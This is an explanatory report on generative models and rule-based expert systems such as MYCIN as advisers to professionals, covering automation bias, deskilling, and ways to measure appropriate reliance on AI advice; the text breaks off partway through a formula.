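# Generative models as expert advisers in knowledge work: human deference, skill and quality control

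## What kinds of machine adviser are being compared?

Knowledge work is non-routine work that produces analysis, judgement, text, code or design. Lawyers, doctors, consultants and programmers do this work, and many of them have taken advice from generative models since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. These models are trained on large amounts of data and produce new text, code or images on request. Earlier machine advisers included the rule-based expert systems that researchers and companies built in the 1970s and 1980s, which reached conclusions by applying if-then rules written down from human experts. *How Generative AI Fits into Knowledge Work*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, argues that generative models come closer than earlier AI to what professionals mainly do, which is to advise and treat clients.

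A doctor using an expert system and a lawyer using a generative model face different kinds of mistakes because the two programs work differently.

### Advice, deference and checking

Suppose a partner at a law firm asks a junior lawyer whether a client is too late to sue a supplier over a broken contract. The junior lawyer types the facts into a generative model and asks for a memo. A minute later she has a two-page memo with the limitation period (the legal deadline for bringing a claim), four court decisions, and the conclusion that the client has until March.

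She defers to the model if she adopts that conclusion in place of her own judgement. She checks it if, before acting, she tests it against evidence other than the memo by opening the four decisions, reading the statute and counting the months again. Rereading the memo to see whether it sounds right is a poor check, because a well-written memo can still give the wrong deadline.

Deference can be reasonable, as when the partner defers to the firm's tax specialists every week. Following an adviser when it is wrong is overreliance, and rejecting its advice when it is right is underreliance. Appropriate reliance means following the right advice and overriding the wrong, which is hard because the junior lawyer must choose before she knows which she has. She can check a memo even if she could not have written it alone. Rousse and Scapini describe an emerging kind of expert, the "AI orchestrator",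 who judges the quality of work they may not be able to do themselves and stays responsible for the result.

Shortliffe and Fagan, who built medical expert systems at Stanford University, split a consultation into three exchanges: the expert asks about the case, recommends something, and explains the recommendation if the client wants to know. In an expert system, the program selected the questions. The junior lawyer's session more or less began with the recommendation, and she chose which facts to type in. If she left out a letter in which the supplier admitted what it owed, which in many legal systems can restart the time limit for suing, the model may well have produced the memo without asking about it.

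### How a rule-based expert system reaches a conclusion

MYCIN, one of the best-known expert systems, was a program that advised physicians on antibiotics for serious infections. A Stanford team began it in the early 1970s, and Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) collected the project's papers in *Rule-Based Expert Systems*. One of them, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, divides an expert system into two main parts, a knowledge base that stores facts and rules about the subject and an inference engine that applies those rules to a case. MYCIN's inference engine contained no medical knowledge. Two Stanford physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, supplied that knowledge, and the team turned it into rules, work that came to be called knowledge engineering. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

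One of the rules, in plain English, is that if the organism is gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows in the presence of oxygen, there is strongly suggestive evidence, of strength .8, that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. A laboratory stain sorts most bacteria into gram-positive and gram-negative.

The engine reaches this rule by backward chaining, starting from a goal and working back to the facts that would settle it. Shortliffe describes the first steps in *Details of the Consultation System*.

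1. The top rule concerns the patient. If some organism requires treatment, draw up a list of possible drugs and choose the best.
2. To test that condition, the engine retrieves the rules that bear on whether an organism requires treatment. One of them covers organisms associated with significant disease.
3. Significance is now the goal. Another rule makes an organism probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body.
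4. No rule can infer where a culture came from, so the program prints a question for the doctor.

The answer lets the engine finish the rule it had left open, then the rule that depended on that one, and so on back up the chain. The engine requests laboratory results straight away. It tries to use other rules to derive anything that even a doctor would have to infer, such as whether an organism is a contaminant, and asks the doctor only when those rules give no answer.

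Medical facts are rarely certain, so every value carries a certainty factor, a number from −1 (disproved) to +1 (proved). Suppose the case record holds gram-negative at 1.0, rod-shaped at .8 and oxygen-tolerant at .6. The engine takes the lowest of the three, .6, as the certainty of the whole "if" part. It multiplies that by the rule's strength, .8, and records Enterobacteriaceae at .48. If any condition had been .2 or lower, the engine would have dropped the rule and skipped its remaining conditions.

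When another rule supports the same conclusion, the program combines the existing factor, X, with the new one, Y, to get X + Y(1 − X). A further rule worth .5 would remove half the remaining doubt, raising .48 to .48 + .5 × .52, or .74. The program then uses its conclusion about the family in rules about the exact species. For each species that is likely enough, a treatment rule lists drugs with the probability that the organism will be sensitive to each, taken from Stanford's own laboratory. For *Pseudomonas*, the probabilities are .96 for colistin and .65 for carbenicillin. The program checks for reasons not to give this patient the best candidate, then prints its recommendation.

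Certainty factors were less exact than their arithmetic suggests. A factor is roughly (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)), where P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence and P(h|e) the probability after it, so a rise from 20% to 84% would give .8. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the project's closing chapter, concedes that the attempt to ground the factors in probability theory was flawed. The numbers mixed the strength of the evidence with the importance of acting on it, and enough small pieces of evidence would push every hypothesis towards .99. The experts who wrote the rules needed only four or five grades of strength.

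### How a generative model produces an answer

Developers have a generative model learn the structure of the data itself instead of writing rules of this kind for it, as *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) explains. A typical language model treats text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the request and everything produced so far. The software picks one, adds it to the string, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the predictions fit the text, and later rounds favour answers that people or automatic tests score highly. The weights come to encode a great deal of correct law, because correct law helps to predict legal writing. But no step in the basic procedure checks a finished sentence against a record of what is true. A case citation has a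 rigid form (two parties, a year, a volume, a page), and a model that has learnt the form can fill it with the details of a case that never existed. The patterns that make prose fluent occur millions of times in the training data, while the holding of an obscure decision may occur once or never, so the model tends to remain fluent even when it is inaccurate. A search tool helps a good deal by letting the model fetch the decision first, though the model can still misstate what it fetched.

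### The two advisers point by point

| | Rule-based expert system | Generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | One narrow field | Almost any subject people write about |
| Source of knowledge | Rules that experts stated | Patterns in training data, plus any documents at hand |
| Repeatability | Same inputs, same advice | Wording, and sometimes the conclusion, varies |
| Outside its competence | Sometimes a visible stop, sometimes bad advice | Often a fluent answer all the same |
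| Who can correct an error | An expert who edits the rule | The user for one conversation, the developer for the model |
| Stated reasons | The rules actually used | New text that may not match the computation |

MYCIN was narrow by design. *Major Lessons from This Work* recommends the method for problems with a bounded vocabulary and a fixed list of possible answers, and MYCIN's list held 120 organisms. Building even this narrow system took years, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recalls that expertise was hard to obtain and kept changing with regulations and conditions. A generative model avoids this bottleneck, but nobody can print out a list of what it contains.

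But expert systems were less transparent than that printout suggests, because a doctor could read every one of MYCIN's rules without learning why it held. The rule format did not distinguish between a chance association at one hospital, a causal law and a definition. William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN team, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that the rules compress deeper models of disease, and that only those models can justify them.

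Expert systems are clearly more repeatable than generative models. A faulty rule gives the same bad advice every time, which makes the fault easier to find. Workshop material in *How Knowledge Workers Think Generative AI Will (Not) Transform Their Industries* (2023) lists variable responses among the basic characteristics of generative models. Responses still vary in ordinary use because the software usually picks each token partly at random. Two junior lawyers who ask the same question can therefore receive different memos. Disagreement about a deadline is a useful warning, but agreement is only weak evidence that the memos are right, since the same training can produce the same mistake twice.

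People most often contrast the two by how they behave at the limits of their competence. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) describes generative systems as adaptable and classical programs as brittle. The Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy had already called expert systems brittle in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense* (1984), because they were hard to extend and usually gave no sign of their own limits. In one of his two examples, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response" when given bacteria that scientists had identified only after the program was finished, such as the cause of Legionnaires' disease. In the other, it recommended only two weeks of tetracycline for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. A doctor who got the first reply would know to look elsewhere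 for help. The second looks like ordinary advice, though McCarthy took comfort that any physician would know to treat the diarrhoea. Generative models far less often stop at input they don't recognize. Developers do train them to decline or flag doubt, but when that fails the result resembles the cholera case, and it can happen in any field the user asks about, including those where the user lacks the background knowledge that a physician would have.

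Machine advisers differ in who can correct them. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes a separate program that infectious-disease experts used to update the knowledge base, and an edited rule took effect at once. The team intended other physicians only to consult the program, however. With a generative model, the junior lawyer can type that a higher court has overruled the second case and get a revised memo in seconds, but a colleague who asks the same question the next day may get the same error. The firm can add standing instructions or a library of documents. Generally, only those who hold the model's weights can change the model itself, and the mistake is usually not stored in any single weight.

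*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, shows how MYCIN answered the commands WHY and HOW from a stored record of the rules it had tried, so the reasons it printed were the ones that produced its advice. A generative model produces its explanation token by token, as it does its answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes how the model reached the answer.

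### The "generative artificial expert"

Sowa and Przegalinska (2025), in *From Expert Systems to Generative Artificial Experts*, propose the term "generative artificial expert" for an adviser that would combine the expert system's specialisation with the generative model's range. They define it by seven traits, and their abstract highlights four: specialised domain expertise, bounded autonomy (freedom to act within set limits), a synthetic persona, and multimodal generation (output in more than one medium). They present the concept as a leap from expert systems, made possible by growing research on human-AI collaboration and increasingly capable generative models.

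The word "leap" fits some of the differences between expert systems and generative models better than others. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) observes that expert systems depended on their designers for both data and inference rules and could not learn patterns from data. Generative models can, and that is a large change. But the older programs were better at giving repeatable answers and at explaining how they had actually reached them.

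The proposal is also only a concept. Sowa and Przegalinska derived it from a literature review by abductive reasoning, looking for the idea that best explained what they had read. They do not cover technical design, and they use illustrative examples instead of experiments. Their paper therefore gives no evidence that an adviser with these traits gives better advice than a plain chatbot, or that people would rely on it more appropriately.

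They wrote in 2025 that no such expert existed yet, though some were starting to emerge. Judged by the four traits in the abstract, that is already out of date. The relevant systems are agents, which CSET's *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* describes as a language or multimodal model plus "scaffolding" software that connects it to tools such as a browser. Multimodal work is now routine. These systems also have expertise. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* reported as early as April 2025 that AI could do many tasks that had until recently required highly trained professionals, and agents have improved a great deal since. Much of that expertise belongs to general-purpose models, to which a firm adds its own documents and instructions, so "specialised" describes them less well than "expert".

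Persona is the least reliable of the four traits. IT Brew's *Should everyone have an AI teammate* (2025) reports that the company Personal AI sells "teammates" with personas and long-term memory. *Personalities at Play* (2026) finds that language models can display sharply different personalities, but warns that how consistently they keep a persona can vary by personality trait, setting and model provider. Persona is also the least novel of the four, in a small way, because the "then" part of MYCIN's treatment rules, in their English version, already began "I recommend therapy".

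*From Prompts to Context* (2026) distinguishes generative AI as a tool that carries out tightly specified subtasks, as a partner that helps with exploration and refinement under supervision, and as an autonomous agent. Agents of 2026 work at all three levels, depending on the permissions people give them. At the autonomous level, a person sets the goal and the constraints, and the system works out the means. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that this autonomy reduces human control and oversight. Such bounded autonomy matters most for the junior lawyer. If an agent searched a case database, kept four decisions and discarded thirty before it produced the memo, the lawyer has more to check than the four citations.

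## How did people work with rule-based expert systems?

Doctors never used MYCIN routinely to treat patients, although its advice did well in tests. Later programs became part of daily work in cockpits, audit firms and accounting offices, where people were more likely to rely on them too much.

### The trial of MYCIN's advice

The MYCIN team's first evaluation was hard to interpret because the judges knew where the advice came from and disagreed about the best treatment. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) hid the source of the advice from the judges. A physician who did not know the program's methods chose ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital's records. At most three could be viral, and the set had to include tuberculous, fungal and bacterial cases.

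The team ran MYCIN on a written summary of each case and gave the same summaries to five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. These prescribers could consult any textbook and take as long as they liked. Including the treatment the hospital had given, there were ten prescriptions per case. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that a computer had written some of them. A prescription counted as acceptable if the rater thought it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

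| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings (of 80) | Cases where most raters approved (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. The hospital's doctors, like MYCIN, never missed a treatable organism, but they did it by prescribing broadly. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

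MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was two ratings out of 80. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers differed but did not establish that the program beat the faculty, and the trial covered only ten cases. Matching Stanford's specialists on hard cases was still a striking result for a 1970s program. But no doctor in the trial received MYCIN's advice, so the results could not show whether doctors would prescribe better with the program or notice when it was wrong. Yu and colleagues listed MYCIN's acceptability to physicians and its effect on patients as open questions.

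### Why good advice stayed out of the clinic

The MYCIN team never ran the clinical trial that might have answered them. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter in the collection by Buchanan and Shortliffe, attributes this mainly to "mundane reasons". Data on antibiotic use showed that doctors needed help, but most doctors seemed satisfied with their own choices. To consult MYCIN, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of typed questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a consultation could have taken half an hour or an hour.

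MYCIN also controlled the conversation. Its developers had chosen backward chaining largely so that the program could ask narrow questions and would not have to understand free-form English, which they expected it to do badly. As a result, a doctor who knew the crucial fact at the start had to wait until the program asked for it.

The researchers stopped developing MYCIN in late 1978, partly because they wanted to move on to new problems, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and two of the physicians who supplied medical knowledge were leaving Stanford. Within five years, a new generation of antibiotics had made much of MYCIN's advice out of date.

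Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians what they would want from a computer consultant. Eighty-five had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or local doctors who had not. The physicians rated the ability to explain its advice highest, at 1.42 on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important), followed by access at any time and place, at 1.14. Never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45, and never making an error in treatment scored −0.25. These doctors seemed willing to take advice from a program that could make mistakes if they could see its reasons.

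Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a dogmatic system even if its advice was accurate. Their survey supports this only weakly, because it recorded what doctors said they wanted rather than what they used. The sample was also local, and only 41% of the doctors outside the course replied. MYCIN's history does not fit the conclusion well, since the system could explain its advice and still did not reach the clinic. It fits the second demand on the list better.

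The group's next program, ONCOCIN, fitted into doctors' existing work. It advised on chemotherapy for cancer patients in experimental treatment plans, and the Stanford oncology clinic began limited use in May 1981. Doctors normally filled in a paper form at each visit. With ONCOCIN, they entered the same information on a screen in whatever order they preferred, and as they typed, the program worked out a treatment plan that they could then accept or change. A session took five to seven minutes, and doctors needed half an hour of training.

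### What WHY and HOW explained

MYCIN's explanations began as a tool for finding bugs. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Shortliffe added a command called RULE that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. His colleagues realised that an English version would help doctors as well. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added HOW.

Scott and colleagues print a session in which MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program explains that the answer will help determine the organism's category, lists what it has already established (a gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen), and prints the rule that needs the missing fact. A second WHY moves up one step in the chain, to the rule that uses the category to identify the organism. The doctor can also move down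 the chain by typing HOW. For the finding about oxygen, the program cites another rule and the certainty that rule produced. For the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question, so a doctor who had typed in the wrong stain could have found the mistake.

Clancey then tried to teach medical students with the same rules, through a tutoring program called GUIDON. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983), he reports his surprise at how little the explanation facility could help a student. His best-known example is the rule against prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule includes neither fact. A student who asked WHY would see only the rule, not the reasons for it, and so could not judge when a dangerous infection might justify an exception.

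The rules also left out the experts' strategy. An expert might have a good reason to consider one disease before another, but MYCIN tried competing rules in the order in which the team had entered them. That order was accidental, so a student who copied it would not have learned how an expert chooses what to consider first. The experts could not always fill the gaps either. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively, because they no longer needed the intermediate steps for ordinary cases.

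Part of the remedy was a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. Its explanation of a rule about alcoholism, for instance, was that an alcoholic patient may breathe in secretions that carry organisms from the mouth and throat to the lungs, and has weaker defences against them. Readers still had to work out the rest of the infection's course themselves. MYCIN's trace was mainly useful to people who already knew enough medicine to judge each rule.

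### Errors of omission and commission

MYCIN's builders had worried that doctors would ignore their program, but aviation researchers worried that pilots would look at nothing except the automated aids already in their cockpits. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, uses its title term for the errors people make when they treat an automated cue as a substitute for looking carefully at the evidence. The term also describes the tendency behind these errors, which is to act on an aid's advice, or miss what it fails to flag, without using other available evidence.

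It produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not point it out. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. The junior lawyer could overlook a second claim with an earlier deadline because her memo never mentioned it, or file too late because the memo gave the wrong month.

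Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment she ran with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button when their aircraft passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

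Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65%), and only one of them followed none. On average, they estimated that the aid successfully announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith in the aid is a poor explanation for their errors.

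The students with the aid did better overall than those without it, responding correctly to 88.67 events out of 100 compared with 83.68. They gained about 11 correct responses where the aid was right and lost about 6 where it was silent or wrong. If those rates held, the aid would stop being worthwhile once it failed on roughly one event in five. That figure is only a rough guide, because people would probably watch a less reliable aid more closely, but it shows why counting overreliance errors is not enough to judge whether an aid is worth having.

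In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and Skitka tested several remedies. A second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. Nor did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid, or telling students during training that they must verify. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error and how to prevent them followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 under ordinary training. This teaching did not reduce errors of omission, perhaps because people have nothing on the screen to check when the aid gives no instruction.

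Professional pilots also acted on false computer warnings. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a display falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway, then wrote on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

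Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to check the automation against other cues and made fewer errors. However, this result came from an analysis after the fact, and careful pilots may simply feel more accountable. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing confirming cues that had never appeared, which is a good reason to distrust professionals' own accounts of how thoroughly they check a machine.

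### The theory of technology dominance

The accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed their theory of technology dominance in 1998, partly to explain why large professional firms had almost entirely abandoned expert systems after a decade of enthusiasm. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022), a draft of the extension that appeared in 2023, states the original eight propositions and adds to them.

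The first four concern reliance, which in this theory means using the system's reasoning and output in one's own decision. Among people with low to moderate experience, those with less experience rely more. Experienced people rely more when the task is complex, when they know the system well, and when it seems to approach the problem as an expert would. The original theory called this last condition cognitive fit. The extension renames it cognitive congruence because experienced users can judge only whether the system matches their own idea of expert reasoning, which may not be the best way to solve the problem.

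Two more propositions concern the quality of the resulting decisions. The first is that novices are most at risk of deciding badly, because they are weak at gathering and interpreting the facts the system needs and lack the knowledge to tell whether its answer is reasonable. The second is that experts, who can do both, should decide better with an expert-level system than alone.

The last two concern long-term effects. Continued use erodes the user's own skill, and if a whole profession relies on such systems for long enough, its knowledge stops advancing. Arnold and Sutton reasoned that professionals build and maintain expertise through the detailed work that the system takes over.

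The extension tries to explain how this happens. Novices spend their effort operating the system instead of thinking about the decision, and come to believe they know more than they do. Experts who hand over the cases they trust the system with go through what Sutton and colleagues call a "skill layoff", and after a long one they face the same dangers as novices. The loss of skill is more likely when the system hides how it uses information.

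Sutton and colleagues also review evidence on audit-support systems, software that guides auditors through their work. In 2011 Seow compared two systems for assessing a company's internal controls, the procedures that guard against error and fraud. One made users go through a fixed list, marking each control present or absent. The other showed a similar list but let users write down strengths and weaknesses freely. Users of the fixed list missed more of the weaknesses that it did not mention, another case of the error of omission. In 2014 Dowling and Leech found that junior auditors using a new, restrictive system at a major firm thought they were better auditors than their predecessors because the tasks were so easy to complete. In a 2020 study by Stensjö, junior auditors admitted that they did not really know what they were doing when they completed automated tasks.

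The predictions about experts have held up less well. In one study of insolvency professionals, the system increased bias among novices while experts used it to reduce theirs, as predicted. Recent results are more doubtful, which Sutton and colleagues blame on systems that give the expert too small a part in the decision. They may be right, but their explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because a critic can call almost any disappointing system insufficiently collaborative.

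### The accountants who forgot

Most of these studies observed people at a single point in time, but deskilling takes years. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, described a case where it had already happened. They went to a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees to ask about automation in general, and discovered that experienced accountants there could no longer do part of their job.

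The task was fixed-asset accounting, which tracks long-lived property such as machinery and spreads its cost over several years. This is unusually difficult in the firm's country because a company's accounts and tax forms can show different depreciation figures. If nobody reconciles them, the differences build up for years and become hard to trace. There is little official guidance, so accountants learn mainly by practice.

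For seven years a specialised program had done this work automatically. The firm then dropped it to simplify its computer systems, and the replacement automated less. Three experienced accountants told the researchers they were struggling with the task, and one described "feeling uncertain" about how to do it. Staff had to go through a laborious period of relearning on the job.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a feedback loop.

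1. The program does the work well, so people rely on it more.
2. Reliance breeds complacency, the assumption that all is well, among managers as well as accountants.
3. Complacent people pay less attention to what the program is doing, to keeping up their own competence and to whether the output is right.
4. Their skills fade, which makes the program harder to do without and brings them back to the first step.

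The model builds on a pattern that systems theorists call "shifting the burden". A tired person who drinks coffee instead of improving their sleep feels better at once, but puts off the real remedy and comes to need more coffee. In the firm, the automation similarly removed the daily pressure to understand the work. Workers and managers may not notice the change while the program is running, because the work still gets done.

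The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, two of them from the company that supplied the program and one from a professional association. Nobody tested the accountants' skills before or after, and people looking back may misjudge how much they once knew. The relearning is harder to dispute, because it took up working time at the firm. But we can't tell from a single firm how common such losses are. Not every loss is harmful, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that people should let obsolete skills go. This loss was a problem because the accountants were still responsible for work they no longer understood.

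### What carries over to generative models

MYCIN's history is weak evidence of whether professionals will use a generative model. MYCIN was kept out of the clinic because terminals were scarce, consultations were slow and the program could not take in a plain description of the patient. A lawyer or doctor today can describe a case to a generative model in ordinary language and get an answer in seconds. Doctors in the 1970s had to make a special effort to get a machine's advice, so their experience cannot show how people behave when advice is always available.

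The research on automation bias is a better guide to the kinds of error to expect than to their rates. Both kinds can occur whenever an aid is usually right and other evidence is available, whatever software produces the advice. But the students in the cockpit studies could check an instruction at a glance against infallible gauges. A lawyer who checks a memo has to find and read the cases, and even then the answer may be open to dispute, as it was among the specialists who rated MYCIN. The extra effort might make her check less often than the students did, while professional duty and the lack of time pressure might make her check more. The cockpit results cannot be used to tell which effect is stronger.

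Technology dominance theory needs some adjustment for generative models, because it compares a user's expertise with that of a system built for one field. A contract lawyer can ask the same model about contracts and then about foreign tax, going from expert to novice without anything on the screen to indicate the change. Cognitive congruence also becomes a less reliable signal, because a model can give expert-sounding reasons that are not the ones behind its answer.

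The accounting case suggests that researchers can detect lost skill by looking at what people can do when the tool is unavailable or wrong. The accountants had handed over the whole task, so their case does not show how fast skills fade in someone who still frames the question, challenges the answer and edits the result. Only direct tests of people who work with present-day AI can measure that. A professional who lets an agent do all the work from the first document to the final draft is in much the same position as the accountants.

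## How can justified deference be told from overreliance?

For seven years the accountants' program worked well, and on almost any day the accountants were right to accept its figures. People may agree with an adviser because they worked out the same answer or have good grounds to think the adviser knows better, so agreement is not an error in itself. To find overreliance, researchers have to compare each decision with the correct answer, or a whole series of decisions with the best result anyone could have reached on the same information.

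These two comparisons can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the junior lawyer thinks the client's claim expired in January, the memo gives March, and she has no time to look further. If she knows that the model is right in three out of four such disagreements, she should go with March. She will be wrong one time in four, and anyone judging that case alone would conclude that she overrelied, even though March was the better choice given what she knew.

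### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose a user answers 100 questions that each have two possible answers, such as whether a claim is still within its deadline. She writes down her own answer, sees the adviser's, and then decides. The adviser is right in 80 cases and the user's first answer is right in 60, and their errors are independent. Both are then right in 48 cases (60% of 80), only the adviser in 32, only the user in 12, and neither in 8. When both are wrong they give the same answer, so they disagree in 44 cases (32 + 12). If she keeps her answer whenever the adviser agrees with it, her final score depends only on what she does in those 44.

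| What the user does in disagreements | Right advice followed (of 32) | Wrong advice rejected (of 12) | Correct answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows | 0 | 12 | 60 |
| Follows in 75%, whoever is right | 24 | 3 | 75 |
| Always follows | 32 | 0 | 80 |
| Follows 85% of right advice and 40% of wrong | 27.2 | 7.2 | 82.4 |
| Always picks whoever is right | 32 | 12 | 92 |

The user who follows in 75% of disagreements regardless of who is right rejects 3 pieces of wrong advice and 8 pieces of right advice. She would score 5 points more by deferring every time. If she follows in a random share q of disagreements, her expected score is 60 + 20q, so each random override lowers her score on average. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove more generally that in two-answer tasks, someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong will not, on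 average, beat an adviser that is right more than half the time.

Overriding advice helps only if the user rejects more wrong answers than right ones. The user who follows 85% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice rejects 7.2 wrong answers and 4.8 right ones, which puts her 2.4 points ahead of full deference.

Indiscriminate scepticism can therefore be worse than full deference, and even a sceptic with some ability to spot errors can lose many points. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets, mostly with older classifiers as advisers. When people's first answer differed from the advice, they adopted correct advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. A user with those rates would score about 68.5 in the example, because she would catch nearly 10 of the 12 errors but discard 21 of the 32 correct answers.

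People can also come to accept less advice even when all of it is good. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of personal finance decisions with advice that was always appropriate. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of it as the session went on. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing the advice against their own opinion.

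The more accurate an adviser is, the less often a user can usefully disagree with it. Schoeffer and colleagues show that a user can outperform an adviser of accuracy p only by agreeing with it in a share of cases greater than 2p − 1. This threshold is 60% for an adviser that is right 80% of the time and 90% for one that is right 95% of the time. Users of a very accurate model therefore need strong grounds for each override.

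The example treats all mistakes as equally serious, but a lawyer facing a missed deadline would not. Its result also depends on the user's and the adviser's errors being independent. If the user were right only where the adviser was also right, she would still score 80 even if she could always tell good advice from bad. The arithmetic is a reason not to override the adviser at random, but it is not a reason to avoid checking, since a user who opens the court decisions gets new evidence about which answer is right.

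### What the formulas measure

The simplest measures record only how often people go along with the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two of them. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the adviser's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the adviser's answer. In the example, the users who score 82.4 and 92 each match the adviser in 88 cases and switch in 32 of 44 disagreements, so both measures are the same for the two users. A user who never switches still agrees with the adviser in 56 cases.

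For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives the example of a person who first estimates 150, receives the advice 163 and settles on 155. The person moved 5 of the 13 points towards the advice, so the weight is 5/13, or 0.38. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. An average weight can also mislead, because a mean of 0.3 could come from a group in which everyone moved 30% of the way to the advice, or from one in which 30% adopted it and the rest ignored it.

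The weight of advice does not depend on the true answer. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) found that people tended to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. Whether that is a mistake depends on who is more accurate, which *The Effectiveness of Imperfect Weighting in Advice Taking* treats separately from how much weight people give advice.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, bring in the true answer with a pair of ratios:

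- Relative AI reliance = cases where the user switched from a wrong first answer to right advice / all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right.
- Relative self-reliance = cases where the user kept a right first answer against wrong advice / all cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong.

The user who scores 82.4 has a relative AI reliance of 0.85 and a relative self-reliance of 0.60. Both ratios leave out the cases where the user and the adviser agreed from the start, because these don't show whose judgement the user relied on. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), which compares labelling schemes, describes an older convention that counts every final decision matching wrong advice as overreliance. That convention makes little sense here, because even the user who never follows the adviser would overrely in 8 of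 the 20 cases where it is wrong. But leaving out those 8 cases also has a drawback. The adviser's agreement falsely reassures the user in these cases, and neither ratio would credit a user who checked and corrected the same wrong answer.

Either ratio is easy to misread on its own. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants who received advice without explanations accepted about 30% of the right advice (relative AI reliance) and rejected about 72% of the wrong advice (relative self-reliance). They therefore accepted about 28% of the wrong advice, nearly the same share as of the right advice, and mostly kept their own answers whatever the advice was. The high self-reliance figure is weak evidence that they could recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues took it as a sign of this.

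An overall rate of appropriate reliance combines how often people follow correct advice with how often they override wrong advice, so it can't show which of the two improved. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. Yet participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). Researchers therefore need to report both rates separately.

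Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two rates without losing that distinction. Berger and colleagues call following right advice a hit and following wrong advice a false alarm, counting only disagreements. Sensitivity is then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

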